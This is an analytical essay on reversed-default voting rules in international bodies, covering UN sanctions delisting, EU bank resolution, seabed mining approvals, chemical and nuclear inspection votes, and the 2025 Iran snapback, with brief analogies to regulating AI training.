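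Pressure from European courts led the Council to change how names are removed from the list. Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the committee listed in October 2001, challenged the EU's freezing of his assets and won in 2008. Biersteker and van den Herik (2026), in *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions*, described the resulting fear at the UN that if their highest court ordered European states to stop carrying out binding sanctions, other states might stop too. In 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal. Two years later, after proposals from the first Ombudsperson, Kimberly Prost, it reversed the voting rule so that a recommendation to remove a name would stand unless members voted it down.

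The current version is in resolution 2734 of June 2024, and the Dutch treaty gazette printed its English text in *Handvest van de Verenigde Naties* (Tractatenblad, 2024). The Ombudsperson spends four months gathering information from governments and two months in dialogue with the petitioner, and can extend each stage by two months. The committee then has 30 days to consider the report. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions on that person end 60 days later unless all 15 members agree to keep them. The process normally takes about nine months.

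The default also follows the Ombudsperson's advice when that advice is to keep a name on the list, so the sanctions continue. A committee member can still propose removing the name, but the proposal needs the usual consensus.

By September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases that went through the full process, granting 71 requests and denying 31, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). The total includes cases from before the voting rule was reversed in 2011, so it does not isolate the effect of the new rule. But Biersteker and van den Herik found that the committee has never united to reject a recommendation to remove a name. Kadi came off the list in 2012, on the Ombudsperson's advice.

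Tzanakopoulos (2013), in *Falling Short*, called the removal only "quasi-automatic", and the 2024 text still contains an exception. If the committee does not agree to keep a name, any member can have the question sent to the Security Council. The Council then has 60 days to decide, and its permanent members can use their vetoes. The text is unclear about what happens if the Council also fails to decide. It says the sanctions continue "for that period", which suggests they end after 60 days, but also "until the question is decided by the Security Council", which suggests they could continue indefinitely. A permanent member that wanted to keep a name would have reason to prefer the second reading.

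Because the Ombudsperson's advice is so hard to overturn, governments have a reason to try to influence it. In November 2023 the Ombudsperson, Richard Malanjum, told the committee that nobody had ever approached him, directly or indirectly, about how to decide a case. He also warned that the post's contract and its place within the UN did not fully guarantee the Ombudsperson's independence (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2023).

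The procedure also needs a working committee. The 60 days start only when the committee has finished considering the report, and the chair puts requests on the agenda and passes disputed cases to the Council. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026) shows that the committee had no chair in early 2026 and that the Council's president was acting instead. Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that members had still not agreed on the year's committee chairs by August, mainly because of a dispute over who should lead the committee on Iran.

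Governments have not extended the reversed vote to the Council's other sanctions lists. People on those lists must use a weaker office in the UN Secretariat, although the Council strengthened it in July 2024. Biersteker and van den Herik reported broad but not universal support for extending the Ombudsperson's role to all the lists.

### Twenty-four hours to object to a bank rescue

When a large bank in the euro area is about to fail, the authorities must act before customers withdraw their money. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, draws up a scheme that may cancel the bank's shares, write off some of its debts and sell what remains. Under a 2014 regulation, the scheme can take effect only if neither the Commission nor the Council objects within 24 hours of receiving it.

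The Commission must endorse the scheme or object to the parts that involve discretion. The Council of ministers can act only if the Commission asks it to within the first 12 hours. It can then, by simple majority, object that a rescue is not in the public interest or rule on a major change in the amount taken from the common rescue fund. If the Council finds no public interest in a rescue, the bank goes into ordinary insolvency under national law.

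The Board used this procedure for the Spanish bank Banco Popular on 7 June 2017, and the Commission endorsed the scheme the same day. MLex reported that Banco Santander bought the bank for one euro and that shareholders and some bondholders lost billions. According to Euronews, the Board used its powers again in 2022 on two Balkan subsidiaries of Russia's Sberbank.

Investors then had to work out whom to sue. In June 2022 the EU's General Court dismissed five cases against the Board, the Commission or both, and summarised them in *The actions seeking annulment of the resolution scheme* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022). Although its side had won, the Commission appealed one of the rulings because it believed the court should not have accepted a case against the Board.

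The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed in *Commission v SRB* on 18 June 2024. It held that the Board's scheme has no binding effect until the Commission endorses it, so investors must challenge the endorsement. Under EU case law going back to the 1950s, an institution may not hand wide political discretion to an agency, and the Commission must therefore take responsibility for the discretionary choices in the scheme. The Court applied the same reasoning to Sberbank in *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025), where it treated the Board's scheme as a preparatory act.

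This ruling makes the bank procedure less of a reversed vote than it first appears. Ministers can let a scheme pass by doing nothing, but on the Court's reading the Commission probably has to approve it actively. This has not mattered in practice, because the Commission has had good reason to answer quickly. But if it missed the deadline, investors could argue that no valid decision existed, at a time when the bank might fail that same day.

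### Contracts to explore the deep seabed

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. The foreword to its *Unofficial Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) describes the seabed's resources as belonging "to all of us, collectively", but the voting rules strongly favour the company or state that applies to use them.

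An applicant submits a plan of work, which becomes its contract if the Authority approves it. The Legal and Technical Commission, a group of experts who meet mostly in private, examines the plan and decides by simple majority whether to recommend it to the Authority's council of 36 states. Under the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (United Nations, 1994), the council can reject a recommended plan only by two thirds of those voting, including a majority in each of its four chambers. If the council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

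The need for a majority in each chamber matters more than the two-thirds requirement. Three chambers have four members each: large consumers or importers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, and large exporters from mines on land. Developing states elected to the remaining seats form the fourth. If two of the four investor states vote for a plan, their chamber has no majority against it, and the plan survives even if the other 34 council members vote to reject it. The paragraph does not bar the state sponsoring the plan from being one of those two.

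The default also depends on what the experts advise. If they recommend against a plan or make no recommendation, it needs a two-thirds vote in favour, and a majority of any one chamber can block it. A few votes among the experts can decide whether two states can save a plan or it needs 24 votes to pass.

Industrialised countries had refused to join the original 1982 convention, partly because they doubted that their companies would get access to the minerals. The UN began informal talks in 1990 to meet their objections, which led to the 1994 agreement. The 1982 text already contained the reversed vote. A plan that the experts had recommended could fail only if every council member except the applicant's sponsors agreed to reject it. The 1994 text made rejection formally easier, but small groups of interested states could reliably block it through the chambers.

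The council has approved about 30 exploration contracts, usually openly and by consensus before the 60 days ran out. It is therefore hard to tell how much the default contributed. A member that disliked a plan but knew it could not gather the votes to reject it may have kept quiet.

The council can also decide to extend the 60 days. The agreement does not specify whether this is a procedural question, which takes a simple majority, or a substantive one, which takes two thirds. If it is procedural, 19 states could keep postponing a plan without having enough votes to reject it. This may matter more once companies apply to mine the seabed commercially. A separate two-year rule lets them apply before the Authority has finished its mining regulations.

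### The five rules side by side

| Case | Who makes the finding | Time to reject it | What rejection takes | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO panel report | Panel of usually three experts | 60 days | Consensus, including the winning side | More than 200 reports, none rejected |
| Euro-area deficit fine (2011 rules) | European Commission | 10 days | Qualified majority of euro states, without the accused | Zero fines for Spain and Portugal in 2016 |
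| Removal from the al-Qaida list | UN Ombudsperson | 60 days | All 15 committee members; any one can refer the case to the Security Council | 71 of 102 requests granted by September 2024 |
| Bank resolution scheme | Single Resolution Board | 24 hours | Objection by the Commission, or by a Council majority if the Commission asks for a vote | Banco Popular scheme endorsed the same day in 2017 |
| Seabed plan of work | Legal and Technical Commission | Normally 60 days | Two thirds of votes and a majority in all four chambers | About 30 exploration contracts |

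### What makes a reversed vote hold

The size of the majority needed to reject a finding explains little about whether members reject it. Rejecting a WTO report requires consensus and rejecting a euro fine requires only a qualified majority, but members did not outvote the proposer in either case. Governments that wanted a different result got it by other means.

One of these is to influence the proposer. The Commission was easy to influence in 2016 because it works with the same governments every day and needs their votes for its other plans. A WTO panel is harder to influence because it exists for a single dispute and its members normally come from countries that are not involved. If the two sides cannot agree on the panellists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's director-general to choose them, so the accused government cannot prevent a finding by refusing every candidate. The Ombudsperson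 is somewhere between the two, with a good record so far but weak formal protection.

The proposer's freedom to decide also matters. The Council had just found that Spain had missed its targets, and the Commission could set the penalty at zero without disputing that finding. A WTO panel has no such option because it must say whether a government broke the rules. If experts reported only whether an AI system had crossed a capability threshold, and the treaty fixed the length of the resulting halt, a government that wanted to avoid a halt would have to persuade them to misstate a test result. If the experts could also recommend the length of the halt, the government could ask them to recommend zero days.

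A government that fails to influence the finding can look for a step where the ordinary voting rule still applies. At the WTO, that step has been the appeal. The Dispute Settlement Body also has to adopt a report at a meeting, which a member can prevent by rejecting the agenda. This risk is normally small because the body meets often. It met 24 times in the period covered by the WTO's *Draft Annual Report (2019/2020)* (2020). The seabed rule avoids this problem because a plan counts as approved when the time runs out, whether or not the council meets.

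The Ombudsperson's office continues only if the Security Council renews its mandate by an ordinary vote, which any permanent member can veto. In June 2024 the Council extended the mandate for 36 months, by 14 votes to none with one abstention, so the next renewal is due in June 2027. A permanent member that cannot on its own stop a name from coming off the list could end the whole procedure by vetoing that renewal.

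Drafters could close all of these exits, but then nobody could correct a mistaken finding. Governments created the WTO's Appellate Body because they had given up the power to block panel reports and wanted protection against bad ones. A rule needs more protection against mistakes when its effects cannot be undone. If the Ombudsperson wrongly clears someone, the committee can put the name back on the list, but this requires consensus, and the person may have moved the money by then. Banco Popular's investors had no comparable remedy. The *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 4 October 2024* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) dismissed the appeal of one of them, Aeris Invest, more than seven years after the sale, when even a successful appeal was very unlikely to restore the bank.

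## Votes to approve or to stop an arms-control inspection

A WTO panel or the UN Ombudsperson studies a case before members vote on it. When one government suspects another of hiding chemical weapons or testing a nuclear bomb, there may be little to study until inspectors visit the site, and members can disagree about whether to send them.

An arms-control treaty can require a vote to approve an inspection before it starts, called a green-light vote, or let an inspection proceed unless a vote stops it, called a red-light vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses a red-light vote, so an inspection goes ahead if the council is divided. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which uses a green-light vote, a divided council prevents the inspection.

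### Twelve hours to stop a chemical weapons inspection

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague routinely visit sites that governments have declared. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control, declared or not.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that wants another state inspected sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council at the same time. Preparations begin as soon as the request meets the formal requirements, and the accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The council can discuss the case, but its discussions must not delay the inspectors.

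The Executive Council can stop an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention if three quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. They may do so only if they consider the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. Doubts about the evidence or the timing are not enough, although Article IX does not appoint anyone to check the members' real reasons.

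The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. On other matters of substance it needs a two-thirds majority in favour, which is 28 votes, though in practice it usually looks for consensus, according to the OPCW.

Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may vote. Their exclusion does not lower the threshold, because stopping an inspection requires the votes of three quarters of all council members. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the record of a workshop of 28 experts in Washington, notes that excluding these states therefore has the same effect as counting them as votes for the inspection. If both sit on the council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to stop the inspection, so it goes ahead if at least nine abstain or stay away.

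The short deadline also helps those who want the inspection, which goes ahead if the council fails to meet within 12 hours. The workshop's experts observed that many council delegates were based in Brussels and might not reach The Hague or get instructions from their governments in time. Silence procedures have a similar effect, because a mission that responds too late loses its chance to block a text.

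Once the team arrives, the accused state has more influence. It can propose a different perimeter from the one in the request, and it has up to 108 hours from the team's arrival to grant access inside. It can also shield sensitive equipment and papers unrelated to the convention. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the accused state agrees to an extension. Afterwards, the council reviews whether the requesting government abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether it should pay some of the costs.

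### Thirty votes to start a nuclear test inspection

The test ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions and provides for a worldwide network of sensors that detect shock waves, sound and radioactive particles. If the sensors record something suspicious, any member may request an inspection to find out whether it was a nuclear explosion.

Under the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), the 51-member Executive Council must decide on a request for an inspection within 96 hours of receiving it, and at least 30 members must vote in favour. Otherwise preparations stop and the request goes no further. Members may withhold their votes for any reason. Meanwhile, the Director-General asks the accused state for an explanation, due within 72 hours. If the council approves the inspection, the team must arrive within six days of the request.

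A careless request can waste much of this time. FAS's *Article IV*, a commentary giving the American view of the treaty, explains that the 96 hours run from the original request, even if the requesting state has to correct it.

After the inspection begins, the default changes from one decision to the next:

| Decision | Votes needed, out of 51 | If there are too few votes |
|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | 30 in favour | No inspection |
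| Continue after the progress report, due within 25 days | 26 against, to stop it | Inspection continues |
| Drill for radioactive samples | 26 in favour | No drilling |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days, by up to 70 days | 26 in favour | Inspection ends after 60 days |
| End early because the inspectors recommend it | 34 against, to keep it going | Inspection ends |

The council has 72 hours for each decision after the first. If exactly 30 members approved an inspection and the other 21 later voted to stop it, they would still need five of the original supporters to join them. The supporters could lose four of their 30 votes and still approve drilling. Starting an inspection is therefore the hardest step, and a government that wants to prevent one has its best chance in the first four days.

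The requesting state and the accused state may join the discussion "without voting". If that clause also applies to council members, it has the opposite effect to the exclusion in the chemical weapons treaty, because the requesting state still needs 30 votes but cannot cast one itself.

If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting government pay for the preparations. It can also suspend that government's right to request inspections or to serve on the council.

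### How diplomats arrived at 30

Governments negotiated the test ban from 1994 to 1996 in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history by a researcher who followed the talks there, describes a dispute over inspections that divided the usual allies. The United States wanted inspectors to arrive quickly, because the aftershocks of an underground explosion fade and the xenon gas it releases disperses. It also wanted governments to be able to base inspection requests on their own intelligence, such as satellite data.

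China and Pakistan objected that they had been victims of false American intelligence before. Israel, normally close to Washington, feared that its neighbours would demand repeated inspections of its nuclear facility at Dimona. Israel and Russia wanted to require a two-thirds vote in favour before any inspection, while India and Pakistan asked for either two thirds or three quarters.

In February 1996 Iran proposed a complete draft treaty. A first, limited phase of inspection would have gone ahead unless three quarters of the council voted to stop it, the same threshold as in the chemical weapons treaty. Any later phase would have needed a two-thirds vote in favour. Governments could have based requests only on data from the treaty's own sensors, not on their own intelligence.

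On 28 May the chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, proposed that launching an inspection require a simple majority, or 26 votes in favour. The American delegation said it could accept this. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, said his country could not, arguing that launching an inspection was a matter of substance and required two thirds, or 34 votes. Ramaker kept the simple majority in his text of 28 June and declared the negotiations over. China replied that it would be unable to sign.

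Britain, France and Russia had been ready to accept a three-fifths majority for approving an inspection if China accepted requests based on national intelligence, according to ACRONYM Reports' *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). China had reckoned that the threshold had to be at least 30 votes to prevent the United States and its allies from approving an inspection regardless of the evidence. The United States at first refused to go above a simple majority but gave way in direct talks with China. The final text of 14 August required "at least 30 affirmative votes", one fewer than a strict three-fifths rule would have required, since three fifths of 51 is 30.6.

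China's signature had depended on whether approval required 26 or 30 votes. North America and Western Europe have ten seats on the council and Eastern Europe has seven. If all 17 voted together, they would need nine votes from members in other regions to reach 26, and 13 to reach 30.

The account of China's calculations comes from people close to the talks, but Johnson and ACRONYM are not independent sources, since Johnson was reporting for ACRONYM at the time. The FAS commentary confirms the more general point that the 30-vote requirement was a compromise between supporters of red-light and green-light voting.

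India was furious that Ramaker had reopened the text for China but not for India's demands on nuclear disarmament and the conditions for the treaty's entry into force. It used the consensus rule to block the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where one objection could not stop it. The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions.

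### One divided council under both rules

Suppose a council of 51 members considers a request, and neither the requesting state nor the accused has a seat. Under the test ban rule, an inspection needs 30 votes in favour. Under the chemical weapons rule, it goes ahead unless three quarters of the members, here 39, vote to stop it.

| For | Against | Abstaining | 30 votes needed to start | 39 votes needed to stop |
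|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 18 | 2 | Inspection | Inspection |
| 21 | 18 | 12 | No inspection | Inspection |
| 2 | 38 | 11 | No inspection | Inspection |

In the second row, ten of the first row's supporters abstain. The green-light vote now fails, although opposition has not grown and supporters still outnumber opponents. The abstentions make no difference under the red-light rule, because only votes to stop the inspection count. In the last row, the inspection goes ahead under that rule even with two members in favour and 38 against.

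The rules give the same result only if at least 30 members support the inspection or at least 39 oppose it. Otherwise, the result depends on whether the rule requires a vote to approve the inspection or a vote to stop it.

The choice of rule also changes what each side has to ask of other governments. Under the green-light rule, the accused state needs 22 members not to vote yes. It can ask them to abstain, which is easier for a government to explain than a vote against inspecting a suspected bomb test. Under the red-light rule, the requesting state can ask for abstentions instead, and the inspection goes ahead if at least 13 members do not vote to stop it.

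Abstentions can affect the outcome because both thresholds are shares of all members. By contrast, the OPCW's full conference of member states, like the UN General Assembly, counts only yes and no votes, according to The Trench, a blog on chemical weapons. In April 2021 the conference suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. If abstentions had counted toward the total, the required two-thirds majority would have been 91 votes, four more than the measure received.

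### Why governments have not asked for inspections

No council has ever voted under either inspection rule. The test ban treaty is still not in force because all 44 named states must ratify it first, and nine had not done so at the end of 2008. Indonesia has since ratified, but Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so nine ratifications are again missing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since April 1997. No government had requested a challenge inspection by 2020, when Greengarden, a law student at Georgetown University, argued for the first one in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. No request is publicly known since then.

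Accusations have been common. In 2000 the United States claimed that Iran still had several thousand tons of chemical agents, and Cuba accused the United States of violations at its base in Guantánamo Bay. More recently, Russia has repeatedly accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals. In November, Fenin (2026) reported in *Следствие везли*, an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, that Moscow was counting on a visit by OPCW experts in 2027. Article IX would let Russia demand an inspection in Ukraine much sooner.

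Governments have been reluctant to request inspections partly because a request is a public accusation. Many would see a request made without private talks first as a "slap in the face", in the words of the workshop record. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a government must exhaust such talks before it may ask for an inspection. The European Union disagrees, and the drafting history gives its view good support because negotiators changed "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible". The experts in 2002 thought one or two inspections a year would be healthy. They feared that the longer governments waited, the more dramatic the first request would become.

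A requesting government may also have to reveal how it got its information, or face an inspection in return. Greengarden suggested that several states could make a joint request so that no single state became the target. He also thought the council would probably block a retaliatory request as frivolous. This second reassurance is weak because blocking any request takes 31 votes, so friends of the accused state could protect a retaliatory request as easily as Western governments could protect a serious one.

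Governments might also fear that an inspection would find nothing. Inspectors have only 84 hours and are unlikely to find filled munitions, and the accused state could present the lack of evidence as proof of innocence. The case of Barzah, a research centre near Damascus, shows why this might worry them. The OPCW's council ordered regular inspections there in 2016. Syria delayed the first visit from January to late February 2017, citing security. After another visit that November, inspectors reported no activities that broke the convention. The United States, France and Britain still bombed the centre in April 2018, saying it was part of Syria's chemical weapons programme.

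Greengarden pointed out that a government can ask for another inspection after a failed one. But it would have to persuade other governments to take a second accusation seriously after the first had come to nothing.

In Syria, governments used other tools instead. The OPCW created a fact-finding mission in 2014 and sent it to Douma after the chlorine attack of April 2018. That June, member states voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for attacks, according to al-bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018). They later suspended Syria's voting rights and restored them in July 2026 (Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026)).

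These tools only partly replaced challenge inspections. The fact-finding mission examined places where attacks had happened, while a challenge inspection could have gone to a suspected factory or store. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that inspectors returned after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, with the new authorities' cooperation, and confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014. The bombs seem likely to date from Assad's rule, so inspectors could have found something earlier. It is unclear whether they would have found it in 84 hours, during a war and against the government's wishes.

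Inspections also need funding, whatever the voting rule. The OPCW had no separate fund for challenge inspections in 2002, so the experts expected that a challenge inspection would take money from routine visits. The organisation's finances are now much worse. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported that it lacked a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid, and that it might have to pause its work in Syria. This shortage is too recent to explain why governments requested no challenge inspections in earlier decades.

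### What the missing requests reveal about the default

The case of Syria in 2018 best separates the effect of the voting rule from that of these other obstacles. Greengarden counted 12 council members that had condemned Syria's chemical attacks and supported the air strikes. Eleven were enough to protect a request, so Russia and Syria's other supporters could not have stopped an inspection. The United States and its allies still did not request one, and fear of losing a vote is very unlikely to have been the reason.

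Political risk and fear of failure explain the Syrian case better, because both affect a government before the council becomes involved. They would also discourage requests under a green-light rule, so the lack of requests is poor evidence against the red-light rule. It does show, however, that protecting a request from the council is not enough to make governments submit one. A government that brings a WTO complaint hopes to regain sales for its own exporters, but one that requests an inspection takes most of the political risk itself, while every member benefits if the inspectors uncover a violation.

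The red-light rule may add to that risk. Because it requires no votes in favour, the requesting government cannot point to 30 others that agreed with it. Winning a green-light vote would show that support, but losing one would be a public defeat. Nobody can say whether the support or the risk of defeat matters more to governments until the test ban treaty enters into force and one of them requests an inspection under it.

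Another possibility is that the rule has deterred some governments from violating the convention, because any rival could send inspectors at short notice. This is impossible to rule out from the record, since violations that never happened leave no evidence. But the rule did not deter Syria, which joined the convention in 2013 and went on using chlorine as a weapon.

If governments alone could put a suspect AI system on a council's agenda, the same reluctance to accuse a powerful rival could keep them from doing so, and training could continue even under a rule that favoured stopping it.

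## Sanctions that return and mandates that end without a vote

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran favoured accusers even more than the Chemical Weapons Convention favours a government that demands an inspection. Any participating government could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and the sanctions the Council had lifted would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Diplomats call this snapback.

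An expiry clause, by contrast, ends a measure on a set date unless members renew it. Snapback restored the UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025. A year later, an expiry clause ended the mandate for experts to monitor those sanctions.

### Thirty days to save sanctions relief

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It made the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The Security Council endorsed it unanimously in resolution 2231, which also set out the snapback procedure:

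1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes amounts to "significant non-performance". It needs nobody's agreement.
2. Any Council member may then submit a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If none does so within ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
3. The Council votes on the draft within 30 days of the notification. Like any other substantive resolution, it needs nine votes and no veto.
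4. If the Council has not adopted the draft when the 30 days end, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time.

As Mishra explained in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, sanctions on Iran return automatically unless the Security Council votes to continue the relief. They return even if the Council's president never schedules a vote, so a president who opposes the sanctions cannot preserve the relief by stalling.

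Snapback lets a permanent member of the Security Council use its veto to restore sanctions. Russia can normally veto new sanctions on Iran. Under snapback, however, the Council votes on a draft that would keep sanctions lifted, so Russia wants the draft to pass and cannot use its veto to stop the sanctions. The United States, the United Kingdom or France can veto the draft and bring the sanctions back, even if the other 14 members want relief.

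| Votes on the draft | Draft to impose sanctions | Draft to keep sanctions lifted |
|---|---|---|
| 14 for, 1 permanent member against | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| 8 for, 7 abstaining | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| 9 for, 6 abstaining | Sanctions begin | Sanctions stay lifted |

Russia and China voted for this arrangement in 2015. According to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), the American ambassador, Samantha Power, stressed that sanctions would return if Iran broke its promises. The Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, praised the "reliable filters" for settling disagreements. He probably meant the deal's dispute process, in which a commission of the parties, and then their foreign ministers, could try to resolve a complaint before it reached the Council. Ten years later Russia argued that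 the European governments had not completed that process.

### The two votes of September 2025

On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance of the nuclear deal. *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council, sets out their evidence. Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the deal's limit. Several hundred kilograms of this, enriched to 60%, had been unaccounted for since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June. Iran had also cut back monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors.

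The three governments had offered to extend the deal temporarily if Iran restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They could not wait long for an answer, because the main provisions of resolution 2231 were due to expire on 18 October 2025. Russia would also take over the Council's presidency that month.

South Korea, as president of the Security Council for September, introduced the required draft on 8 September. The next day Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. But the agreement set no deadlines, and nobody could have checked Iran's compliance before the 30 days ended.

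On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for the draft, nine Council members voted against it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft received only four of the nine votes it needed, so the American, British and French votes against it were not vetoes in the strict sense that Sievers and Daws use.

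The outcome still depended on the default. If the nine opponents had instead proposed new sanctions and all voted for them, they would have had exactly the nine votes needed, but Russia or China could have vetoed the proposal.

Russia and China tried once more, proposing to extend the deal and resolution 2231 for six months, until 18 April 2026, to give diplomacy more time. France's ambassador said that Iran had refused even minimal steps, such as disclosing where its highly enriched uranium was. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records that the draft failed on 26 September, with the same members voting the same way. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. on 27 September in New York, which was midnight GMT, so some governments give the date as 28 September.

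Snapback gave the Europeans a threat that no other government could veto, but it did not keep Iran within the deal's limits, which Iran began exceeding in 2019. One likely reason is that the United States had restored its own, much harsher sanctions in 2018, so Iran had already lost most of the economic benefits that snapback could take away. The Europeans also held off for years, partly because they could use snapback only once.

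### Disputes over the trigger

China, Iran and Russia called the European notification "null and void" in a letter of 2 September 2025. They argued that the three European governments had lost the right to use snapback by siding with the United States after it left the deal and by keeping national sanctions on Iran. They also said the Europeans had not exhausted the deal's dispute process.

Britain's ambassador, Barbara Woodward, replied that snapback requires only a notification from a participant that believes there has been a significant breach. The wording of Resolution 2231 supports her, because it does not require the notifying state to prove the breach to another body first or to show that it has kept all its own promises. The Europeans had also opened the dispute process in January 2020, though the two sides disagreed about whether the Europeans had completed it.

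The Russian and Chinese position has some legal basis too. In 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted the principle that a state cannot disown its obligations and keep the rights that go with them. The Europeans had themselves used a narrower version of this argument against the United States.

In August 2020 the United States tried to extend a UN arms embargo on Iran that was about to expire, but only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Six days later the United States notified the Security Council that Iran had breached the nuclear deal. The United States had left the deal in 2018 but argued that resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disagreed, including Britain, France and Germany. The Council's presidents, Indonesia and then Niger, took no action. The United States announced in September that the sanctions had returned, but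 almost no other government applied them, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

The Europeans had a better case in 2025 because they had never left the deal. But resolution 2231 appoints nobody to decide whether a notification is valid, so in practice both disputes depended on how many governments accepted the notification. Nearly all of them rejected the American one, while most of the Council accepted the European one.

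Russia and China have had a second argument since 18 October 2025. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes their view that the entire resolution 2231 expired that day, ending all the sanctions and the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme. The Europeans reply that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions expired. The drafters had foreseen this problem, and paragraph 9 of the resolution cancels the planned ending of the sanctions if snapback has already restored them. Russia and China's second argument therefore works only if the September notification was invalid.

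### A sanctions committee without a chair

In 2006, the Security Council passed Resolution 1737, which set up the 1737 Committee to oversee the Iran sanctions. The committee collects information about violations, keeps the list of sanctioned people and companies, and reports to the Council every 90 days. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes that it has no fixed term. In the Western view, snapback therefore restored the committee along with the sanctions, without a new vote.

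The committee decides by consensus, and the Council's 15 members also have to agree on who chairs it. They treat the chairs of all the Council's committees and working groups as a single package, so a dispute over one chair holds up the rest.

Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how this happened in 2026. The United States first opposed Colombia's wish to chair the committee on Haiti, and Colombia gave way in December 2025. The dispute over Iran was harder to resolve. China and Russia did not accept that the 1737 Committee existed and refused any package that included it, while France, the United Kingdom and the United States refused any package without it.

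Colombia then proposed handling the Iran committee separately. Members would informally agree on its chair, the committee would meet to appoint that person, and the Council would announce the other chairs without mentioning the Iran committee. The Western members accepted, although they had strongly opposed this separation. China and Russia still objected because the plan required the committee to meet. By the end of June the Council had gone longer without agreed chairs than in any year since 1979, when it first recorded them in a presidential note.

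Under a 2023 rule, if Council members have not agreed on committee chairs by 1 January, the Council's president takes over the chairs' duties for that month. The rule does not cover later months, but members informally let each new president do the same. Presidents handled only urgent business, partly because they had enough other work. Some members also feared that normal committee work would reduce the pressure to agree on chairs.

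The Security Council's presidency rotates monthly, so what got done depended on who held it. In May 2026 China would not circulate the Iran committee's report, which members had to review before a briefing in early June. Colombia circulated it when its presidency began.

Work also stalled in bodies that had nothing to do with Iran. The working group on children in armed conflict had not adopted conclusions on seven reports published in 2025, including those on Myanmar, South Sudan and Syria. Its 2025 work began late because members did not agree on chairs until 29 May, and it then lost the first half of 2026.

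The majority could still hold meetings. In March 2026 the United States, as Council president, scheduled the Iran committee's 90-day briefing. China and Russia responded by blocking the Council's programme of work for the month. The United States convened the briefing anyway on 12 March, and Russia demanded a vote on the agenda. The vote was procedural, so no veto applied, and members adopted the agenda by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining.

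That vote allowed the Council to discuss the sanctions but did not help the committee enforce them. In April, China and Russia opposed an American request to update entries on the sanctions list and rejected the candidates the UN Secretariat had proposed for the committee's panel of experts.

### The expert panel that never started work

Independent experts do much of the detailed work behind UN sanctions, investigating suspicious shipments and payments, publishing their findings and recommending further action. The Security Council created the Iran panel in 2010 for one year and then had to renew it. *Resolution 2224 (2015)*, for example, extended its mandate to July 2016. When snapback revived the panel in September 2025, it also revived the time limit, and the new mandate was due to end on 26 September 2026.

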